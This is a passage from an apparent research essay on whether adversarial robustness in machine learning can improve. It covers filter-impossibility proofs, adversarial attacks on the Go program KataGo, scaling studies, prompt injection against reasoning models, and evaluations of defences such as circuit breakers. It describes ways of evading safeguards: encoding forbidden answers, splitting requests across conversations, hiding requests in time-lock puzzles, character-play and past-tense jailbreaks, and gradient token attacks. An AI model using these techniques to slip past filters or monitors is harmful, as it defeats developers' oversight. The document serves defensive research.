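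If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so a prompt of three sentences is enough. Lowering α to one in a billion billion raises the result to 4.5, so five sentences are enough. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence to the required prompt length. In experiments with the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20, and found that Llama 2 13B chat changed its behaviour after about as many sentences as the theory predicted.

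The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from weapons-related behaviour. A model's real bad component could not be extracted, so the experiments used a copy of the model trained to misbehave. The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt, and that each new sentence keeps adding evidence at the same minimum rate. Nobody has shown that the dangerous behaviour of current models meets these conditions.

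People probably do not. Few would help build a bomb after reading three well-chosen sentences, although a con artist with more time can get people to act against their interests and values. An attacker also can't erase a person's memory after a failed attempt and try again, as a user can with a chatbot.

The theorem does not cover a behaviour that training removes completely, and a prompt in the right style can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. This supports Redwood Research's suggestion to leave most biology out of the main model's training data. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, not to a system that adds monitors or bans. A company whose model retains dangerous knowledge should still expect some prompt to bring it out, so the theorem is a good reason not to rely on safety training alone.

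### What filters can't catch

Many companies use a filter to block dangerous prompts or answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can do this perfectly by judging what a text means. A user could ask a capable model to write its answer in a code that only the user can read, so any harmless-looking answer might be a forbidden one in code. A filter that sees only answers would therefore have to block all of them to be sure of stopping every forbidden one.

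They also described attacks that no filter can stop by checking one exchange at a time. An attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless ones, asks each in a separate conversation and puts the answers together. Each answer is acceptable by itself, so even a perfect judge of single answers would allow them all.

Both arguments apply to real language models, with limits that Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged. The model has to do the encoding correctly, and a filter that checks the prompt as well as the answer may detect the instruction to use a code. An attacker who splits up a request has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, anyone can get a model to print the letters of the alphabet, but they would already need to know a dangerous recipe to arrange the letters into it.

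A human censor has the same weaknesses, since a person can't read an unknown code or recognise a harmful plan from one harmless piece. But the low bar doesn't require perfect censorship. A company can block text that its filter can't read, with little inconvenience to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues recommended treating this as a computer security problem, with limits on who can use what and monitoring of users over time. Such monitoring could connect requests that look harmless individually.

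*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about filters that are much faster than the model they protect. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which a sender can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. In one design, the solver must square a number repeatedly and can't save time by doing the steps in parallel.

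In the construction, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices of words, and the attacker uses the puzzle to make those choices instead. The model recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and obeys the request. A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle or tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem holds if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and if the filter's developers can query the model but not inspect its parameters. It proves that some models defeat every fast prompt filter, but not that any existing model does. Ball and colleagues acknowledged that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but replied that weaknesses which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency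 network Ethereum. Their broader conclusion, that no filter outside a model can make it safe, goes beyond what a theorem about specially constructed models proves.

They also proved that filtering answers can fail even when the filter has more computing time than the model. For this proof, they constructed both the model and the standard of harm so that harmful answers look exactly like safe ones. They noted that an answer filter is easy to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. Instructions for a known weapon are closer to that easy case than a long business plan whose harm appears only years later. The result is therefore a weaker objection to filters against misuse than to helper models that judge the plans of a very capable system.

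People can't solve a time-lock puzzle by reading it, so both results hold even with human reviewers. A developer has better options against the prompt attack, such as running a filter as large as the main model or examining the main model's internals as it runs. Ball and colleagues objected that a filter that capable would itself need to be aligned. Their objection matters more if the filter might share the main model's bad intentions than if the only adversary is a human user.

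*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves limits on another group of defences, which try to remove injected instructions by rewriting a prompt before it reaches the model. The limits apply when the rewriting leaves harmless prompts usable and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts stay similar. According to the paper, such results should lead to better designs and "not abandonment of defense".

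## Whether capability and compute bring robustness

The classifiers on the image leaderboard are small and do only one thing. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, AI safety researchers often assumed that robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable and general. If they were right, the stall on images would be weak evidence about the systems that alignment needs, and the fourth premise would fail. The post also grants that capability often helps, as when image classifiers become more robust if they first get general training on a large dataset.

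Better models and more computing power also help attackers, so their net effect on robustness depends on whether an extra unit of compute helps the defence more than the attack. A system can become harder to attack every year and still become less secure if attackers' resources grow faster.

### A superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search then examines the positions those moves could lead to. The more positions KataGo examines, the better it plays.

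In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters, and during a game it could only make legal moves.

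Training their first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to end the game while behind on points. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the corrected program produced an adversary with a different trick. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players.

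Even amateurs beat the adversary at Go. Yet one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to win, without a computer's help, more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo examined a million positions per move and 72% when it examined ten million, though Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each setting. Ten million positions is about 2,400 times as many as 4,096, and examining that many takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

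From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was this practice on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had continued. For the second, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and retraining KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new Go program from a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

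| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the move it needs in reply. All the other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. After each round of retraining, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against, but the next adversary usually beat it with a ring of a slightly different shape. People find these variations no harder to defend against than the original.

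The defences did increase the compute that attacks needed. The adversary that won 81% of games against the retrained KataGo won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, and further training stopped improving the adversary. Another adversary, which won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, took 26% as much compute as had gone into the defended program.

The figure of 14% for the original attack overstates how hard defence was, because none of KataGo's training until then had aimed at resisting such an attack. Training against a known attack takes relatively little compute. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to beat them. But a defender who doesn't yet know the attacks has to find them as well as train against them, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

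The evidence from Go weakens the claim that only the image benchmark was at fault. The rules of Go limit what an attacker can do and determine who won, so researchers don't have to choose a limit themselves and there are no doubtful labels. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go also has no basic conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance, since a perfect player would do well at both. Yet the attacked program was not robust, even though it played far better than any person.

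These experiments do not show that robust Go programs are impossible. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program trained only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions where it is weak. They suggest, but did not test, training against a varied population of opponents. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also notes that KataGo has trouble with positions that need careful counting. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still incompetent in some positions, and a more evenly capable one might be harder to exploit.

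### Larger models and more data

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) looked for a trend in robustness across language models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether an email is spam. Their strongest attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text. It uses the gradient to find promising replacements for each added token, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats.

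Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool only on some tasks. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack fooled the smallest one almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the models compared the lengths of two words.

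Those models are now old and small, but studies of newer ones have not found a consistent benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) tested prompt injection against AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. The larger model was more robust in the Llama and Gemma families but not among the Qwen models, although the smallest Qwen model also belonged to a newer generation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models under two kinds of automated jailbreak attack. Claude Fable 5 was the most robust, Opus 4.8 was second, and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, was the least robust.

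Training that makes a model more useful can also make it less robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) attacked one model, Tulu 3, after successive stages of its training. The attacks used ready-made jailbreak templates, such as asking the model to play a character without rules, with ten tries per request. The templates worked on 50% of requests after the model learned from example answers, 67% after it trained on preferences between answers, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

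For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric patterns laid over the picture, changes of artistic style, and noise. Across the networks, the average attack success rate in per cent roughly followed

$$55.5 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(x)$$

where x is the number of training images. Ten times as many images lower attack success by only about 3 percentage points, so a reduction of 10 points would take nearly 1,500 times as many. A similar formula for model size gives a reduction of about 13 points for a network ten times as large. Networks with more data also tended to be larger, so these simple formulas do not fully separate the two effects.

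Careful data selection seemed to matter more than the amount of data. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and networks trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse. None of the attacks adapted to the network, so the results show slow progress against fixed attacks. Networks trained on images covered with one kind of pattern coped with new shapes but not with new colours, much as KataGo learned to handle one ring and then lost to a different one.

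When one language model writes jailbreaks for another, success depends on the capability of both. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, but attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A company with the best model might therefore be fairly safe from this kind of attack until outsiders get a model as good. But the Go adversary was much weaker than KataGo and still beat it, because it had trained against KataGo.

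A successful attack can also do more harm when the model is more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks.

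In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker filled the block with material meant to produce a wrong answer, such as many worked examples that all ended in 42. The attack succeeded more often with longer blocks, but for a block of any given length, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

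Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The highest level thus required roughly twice as many attempts as the lowest, which is useful but far from a solution.

Longer reasoning did little to stop attackers who reworded harmful requests, for example by asking for general information that a criminal could also use. A rewording program succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, since the answers the program obtained did not always break OpenAI's policies. Attackers with access to the network's parameters also did well when they fed arbitrary numbers directly into it in place of words.

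Reasoning also gave attackers new targets. One prompt made the models, especially o1-mini, cut their reasoning short, which made other attacks more effective. Attacks also succeeded more often than usual in the 5% of cases where a model had reasoned longest for its setting. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops in these cases, so an attacker might try to cause such loops deliberately.

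*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed.

The result reversed when attackers could read the reasoning. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is at least

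$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With p at one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, another model's reasoning was free of the injected instructions about 90% of the time at 100 tokens and less than 20% at 16,000. Wu and colleagues caution that the harm depends on the attacker's aim. A password leaked in the reasoning is useful to an attacker who can read it, but an attacker who wants the model to send an email gains nothing if the instruction appears only in the reasoning.

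Two studies suggest that longer reasoning helps most when a model has to work out that something is wrong. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests models on prompts whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines pieces of a long text. One of OpenAI's open-weight models gave safe responses 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning. But *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that a modest amount of reasoning made models slightly worse at detecting attacks in other people's prompts, so developers can't assume that more reasoning will make a model a better monitor.

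Images were a harder case for o1. When Zaremba and colleagues tested it on pictures altered to fool another company's model, the longest reasoning cut attack success only from 46% to 39%. One explanation, from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), is that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if the attack has already corrupted what it sees. In the paper's example, an ordinary model looking at a picture of a weevil concluded that the insect's long snout was absent and gave the wrong answer. After adversarial training of its vision component, the same model mentioned the snout 28 times.

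They also attacked three image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training, with and without an instruction to ignore any text in the image. For the most robust model, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1 (a higher loss means the attacker is further from success). The instruction made almost no difference to the moderately robust model, and the attack succeeded against the least robust one despite it. Longer reasoning seems to multiply the robustness a model already has, so it is a poor substitute for robustness training.

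### The cost of attack against the cost of defence

Howe and colleagues compared the two costs most directly. They put each model through many rounds of adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. They then measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lay close to straight lines, which correspond to

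$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

In the relation A = kD^s, D is the compute that the defender uses for adversarial training, A is the compute that the attacker then needs, and k and s depend on the model. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A. Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 at every model size. If s were 0.7, for instance, a defender who used 1,000 times as much compute would multiply the compute needed for an attack by only about 126. An attacker whose compute had also grown 1,000 times would be better off than before.

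However, the defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction is still an extrapolation, because the largest Pythia model in the study had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

The defender can also spread its compute over more inputs than the attacker can. A developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for every text. This advantage disappears if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. It also doesn't apply to longer reasoning, which uses the developer's compute on every request, including legitimate ones.

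Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data with a preregistered method to estimate how much adversarial training a model needs to bring attack success below 10%. The compute required grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much adversarial training. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model's original training takes about ten times as much compute. The share of compute that goes to defence therefore falls by about 60% with each tenfold increase in model size.

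This is the best evidence that scale can help the defender, but it concerns an attack that the defender trained against, and Canale held the strength of the attack fixed. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models did better than small ones when the attacker moved the extra tokens from the end of a text to a point 90% of the way through, but the training did not reliably protect models of any size when the tokens came at the beginning.

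Attackers can also switch to a method that takes less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 models on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the model with 0.5 billion parameters and the one with 7 billion, it rose 20-fold for a gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for ready-made templates. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a bigger model, because the gradient attack runs the model repeatedly and the larger one has 14 times as many parameters.

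Against the larger model, the templates needed about 23 trillion arithmetic operations and the gradient attack about 400 trillion. A modern AI chip can in principle do 400 trillion in about a second. Making the gradient attack need a thousand times as much computation would add little security while the templates still worked.

On this evidence, developers can't expect the problem to fade by itself, which supports the conclusion that alignment should not depend on adversarial robustness. But if larger models need a smaller share of their training budget for defence, and longer reasoning works better on models that already have some robustness, money spent on robustness may achieve more as AI systems improve. That weakens the case against investing in it.

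## Whether the effort was misdirected

The second premise of the argument from slow progress is that the effort behind the benchmark record was large and competent. Its size is easy to confirm. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini spoke of more than nine thousand papers. His public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of the list.

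Far fewer papers tried to fix the problem. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defence. The team then chose 211 by hand that definitely proposed one, came with code and differed enough to be worth attacking separately. They got the code from only 46 of these to run within a few hours, mostly because the rest relied on outdated software or lacked instructions.

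The papers also covered a narrow range of problems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* observes that most of the research concerned image classifiers, which it calls a poor proxy for transformative AI, and norm-bounded perturbations, which it calls a limited threat model. Defences built for one kind of perturbation often fail against others. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, the models were less accurate than random guessing.

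Most of the networks and datasets were small too, because adversarial training multiplies the computation needed to train a network. Wang and colleagues' large gain on ImageNet came from a much bigger network and far more data, so at least on that dataset, some of the stall came from how little computation researchers had used.

### Chasing the benchmark

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues blame the lack of progress largely on a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers, without enough attention to whether those numbers were right. Later tests got past more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues, often with attacks that already existed when the defences were published. The false successes also gave later researchers a bad foundation.

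Schwinn and colleagues expect research on language models to repeat the pattern, with less chance of anyone noticing. Breaking a language model defence takes more time and computing power than breaking an image defence, so fewer outsiders will try. Researchers also lack a check that they have for image classifiers. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if an unlimited attack fails, the attack is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so researchers can learn little from a failure about either the attack or the defence.

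The proposed remedy is to study simpler problems. A developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only if the user enters a particular hidden phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and could tell at once whether an algorithm had found it. They could also test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than it can judge whether an answer is dangerous.

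This is nearly the opposite of Gilmer and colleagues' recommendation to study attackers who exist. Schwinn and colleagues take the objection seriously, and mention that people could jailbreak most leading models by putting a forbidden request in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Someone who studied only hidden keys would probably never have found it. The two recommendations suit different purposes, since hidden keys work well for comparing attack algorithms but poorly for finding out whether a product is safe.

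Weak evaluation explains much of the wasted effort, but it explains less well why the defences that worked improved so slowly. AutoAttack has given fairly reliable scores for adversarially trained networks since 2020, so researchers could measure their progress well enough. Yet the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by only about eight points over the next four years.

### Neglected ideas in a crowded field

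A field can have many researchers and still leave some approaches almost unexplored, because many of them can be working on the same idea. Carlini and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training that differ in how they train the network but make no difference to someone attacking it. They included only one or a few of these in their collection, since an attack on one would probably work on the rest.

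The strength of the stall as evidence depends far more on the number of separate ideas tried than on the number of papers. Suppose each new approach has a 1% chance of solving the problem, a figure invented for illustration. If all 1,652 possible defence papers were independent attempts, the chance that they would all fail is about one in 16 million, so the stall would be strong evidence that the true chance is much lower than 1%. With 211 independent attempts, the chance that they would all fail is 12%. With 20, it is 82%, so the stall would be hardly surprising.

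Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, list only three ideas that have survived: adversarial training, certification and randomized smoothing. They also point out that standard adversarial training and a faster version of it both revived ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. An approach may therefore be worth trying again even after a few failed attempts.

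Finding few papers about an approach isn't enough to show that it is neglected, because people may have tried it, failed and published nothing. Better evidence would be a small team getting a large gain from an unusual method, and outsiders then attacking it hard without removing most of that gain. Wang and colleagues showed that more scale can help an established method, which isn't evidence of this kind. Zhang and colleagues carried out the best-documented recent test of an unusual method.

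### The multi-scale ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) thought that researchers had put too much effort into adversarial training and too little into rethinking how a network processes images. A person recognises a cat from a stream of slightly different views, as the eyes move and parts of the scene blur, whereas a standard classifier gets one sharp, still picture.

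They therefore gave the network four copies of each image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. An attacker must then find a change that works at several scales and survives the random alterations.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's other idea was to train a small classifier on each layer of the network and combine the answers, so that an attacker would have to fool many layers at once. They had noticed that when an attack made the final layer mistake a dog for a car, most of the earlier layers still represented something like a dog.

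Averaging the layers' scores would not achieve this. Suppose nine layers give "dog" a score of 2 and "car" a score of 0, but the attacker makes a tenth layer give "dog" 0 and "car" 30. The average is 1.8 for "dog" and 3 for "car", so the one corrupted layer decides the result. If the network instead uses the third-highest score for each class, "dog" wins by 2 to 0. The paper's method, CrossMax, works roughly like this, after two adjustments that stop any single layer or class from dominating.

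Without any adversarial training, an ensemble of three such networks had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on CIFAR-100. The best leaderboard results at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%. A small amount of adversarial training raised the ensemble's scores to about 78% and 51%. Fort said the approach used 100 to 1,000 times less computation. People could also make sense of large changes that attacks made to images, such as one that turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle.

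The CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 test images, so a score of 78% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Even at face value, it did not clearly beat the leading defence. The bigger risk was that the random alterations and unusual voting rule had made the gradient useless to AutoAttack, as had happened with many earlier defences.

Zhang and colleagues found that they had. They trained the defence with its released code, confirmed its scores under AutoAttack, and then improved the attack one step at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 100 images from each dataset, with changes of up to 8/255.

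| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, with the gradient averaged over many random alterations | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack. The resulting images still fooled the real network, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the network's weaknesses from the attacker's gradient. None of the steps required a new technique. Zhang and colleagues also ran an existing test that plants adversarial examples in a network and checks whether an attack can find them. The original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time, which would have been a warning.

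The critics, Zhang and colleagues, also made a serious mistake. The first version of their paper put the defence's robustness near zero, but their attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's changes from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, as Fort explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort found the error in December 2024, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it and corrected their results.

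Some disagreement remains. Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. Zhang and colleagues could not test the paper's best networks, including those with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. But even 20% is less than half of what adversarial training achieves on that dataset.

The episode is weak evidence that other unusual ideas will fail. It is one case, and Zhang and colleagues note that the defence mostly combined older ideas that had already failed separately. An ordinary network scores about zero under the same attack, so 11% without adversarial training may still be a real gain. The episode does show that an unorthodox method can score respectably on the standard test and lose most of that score within months, much like the oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues.

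### Training on internal representations

Fort and Lakshminarayanan counted predictions from a network's inner layers as extra votes. Other researchers have applied adversarial training to those layers, mostly in language models. This method, latent adversarial training, works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attack changes the numbers passed from one layer to the next instead of the input text.

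This gets around two difficulties. Internal values vary smoothly, so the attack can follow the gradient in small steps, which it can't do with words. And many different prompts may produce similar internal states, so training against one internal change might protect against prompts that nobody has thought of.

Circuit breakers apply a related idea to harmful answers. The developer records a model's internal states when it produces forbidden material, then trains the model so that the same material leads to quite different states, while keeping its states on harmless text the same. If an attacker gets the model to start a forbidden answer, the model should then produce nonsense. "Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" (2024) reported that the method greatly reduced the success of attacks not used in training, with little loss of ordinary ability.

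Later tests that year were less favourable. Schwinn and colleagues cite two studies in which simple changes to existing attacks broke language model defences that had seemed among the most robust, including circuit breakers. The pattern resembles that of the early image defences, but the comparison is complicated because some of the most effective attacks on these methods alter the model's internal numbers directly, which requires a complete copy of the model. A customer who can only type text into a company's service can't do that, and Schwinn and colleagues accept that such attacks are mostly useful as a tool for developers. But the attacks are a realistic threat to a model whose parameters anyone can download.

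### What made ciphers hold

The comparison with cryptography is the main historical reason to hope that a long run of broken defences can end. Whether we can expect the same in machine learning depends on why AES, the successor to the Data Encryption Standard, has withstood attack.

Cryptographers learned to define security exactly, by stating what the attacker can see and do. They call a cipher broken if anyone finds a method much faster than trying every key. The image benchmark defines robustness about as precisely, with an exact limit on the attacker and a clear test of success. Ten years of work under that definition did not produce a robust classifier, so a precise definition is not enough on its own, and research on jailbreaks does not have one.

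The key matters more, because each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost none for the user. A slightly longer key can therefore put that search beyond every computer on Earth. The Data Encryption Standard had a 56-bit key, with about 72 quadrillion possibilities, while the shortest AES key has 128 bits. Adversarial training gives defenders no such advantage. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, the computation defenders needed rose faster than the attacker's.

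A company can keep its model's parameters secret, but they work poorly as a cryptographic key because they are expensive to replace and attacks computed on one model often work on another. Random alterations, like those in the multi-scale ensemble, can't serve as a key either, because an attacker can average over them.

Cipher designers also have far more freedom, because they can scramble a message in any way that someone with the key can reverse. In a good cipher, changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. A classifier has to do nearly the opposite and give the same answer for every picture that people would call a cat.

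Developers can recover some of this freedom by giving a model a narrower job. Gleave and colleagues note in the FAR.AI post that a program can play noughts and crosses in a way no opponent can exploit. A helper model that chooses among a few permitted actions might be easier to secure than one that has to judge any text, though it would be less useful.

Ordinary software may be a better comparison than ciphers. Most major operating systems almost certainly still have serious holes, as Gleave and colleagues point out, but most attackers can no longer find one. Software security improved without a secret key for every program or a proof that it was free of faults. Similar progress could meet FAR.AI's low bar.

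Cryptographers also had a strong tradition of attacking each other's work. The US government chose AES through an open competition in which rival teams spent years looking for weaknesses in the candidates. Carlini and colleagues write that machine learning academics typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Published attack papers therefore tend to break eight or ten defences at a time, and a defence that nobody attacks can keep its reported robustness score for years.

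### AI research labour

AI agents could do this unrewarded work, and *AutoAdvExBench* was designed to measure whether they can. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual limit so that the defended network misclassifies them. The agent succeeds if the network's accuracy falls below half its level on the unaltered images. The benchmark has 51 real defences, from the 46 papers whose code still ran, and 24 textbook versions from a self-study course, whose developers had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

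In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the textbook defences but only 13% of the real ones. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. In the conference version (2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%, raising the best result on real defences by nine percentage points.

The gap arose mostly because the agents struggled with untidy software, which has little to do with security, so it does not mean that the real defences were more robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed to run only 31 of the 51 real defences in the form an attack needs, found a way to compute gradients through only 22 of those, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of one programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what better programmers could break.

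Agents have since moved from applying known attacks to designing new ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty earlier methods, mostly by recombining them. It argues that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of testing.

Attack research suits AI labour especially well because a computer can check whether an attack lowered the network's accuracy, so an agent can try thousands of variations without a person judging each one. An agent that designs defences can only measure how well they resist known attacks, which doesn't show that they would resist new ones. The easiest way to raise that score may be to obfuscate the gradient, as many people did by accident. Automated defence research will therefore be limited by the quality of the automated attackers that test it.

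That also gives defenders a reason to welcome better attackers. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Even at the higher price, attempting all 1,652 possible defences would have cost about $6,200. The agents of early 2025 would have missed most of the flaws, but an agent that could reliably find them would spare researchers years of building on false results. A company can also run such an agent on its own model before release, with full access to the parameters, which many outside attackers would lack.

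Whether this helps defenders as much as attackers in the long run depends on whether lasting defences exist. Gleave and colleagues suggest that defenders are more likely to win if there are solutions that are hard to discover but extremely hard to exploit once found, as with AES. Abundant labour would then speed up a search that has to succeed only once. If every improvement leaves a new weakness, as each round of retraining did in Go, the same labour will also find the weaknesses faster. Gleave and colleagues say the natural guess from past experience is that the balance between attack and defence stays fixed, so the systems of 2040 would resist the attacks of 2020 but fall to newer ones.

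## Language-model safeguards since 2025

Early in 2025, Rando and colleagues warned that ten more years of research on attacks and defences might bring no meaningful progress, because language models pose a harder problem than image classifiers did. Since then, developers have put much stronger safeguards around some models, and testers have spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. Their results can be used to test the argument from slow progress against systems much closer to the ones alignment researchers worry about.

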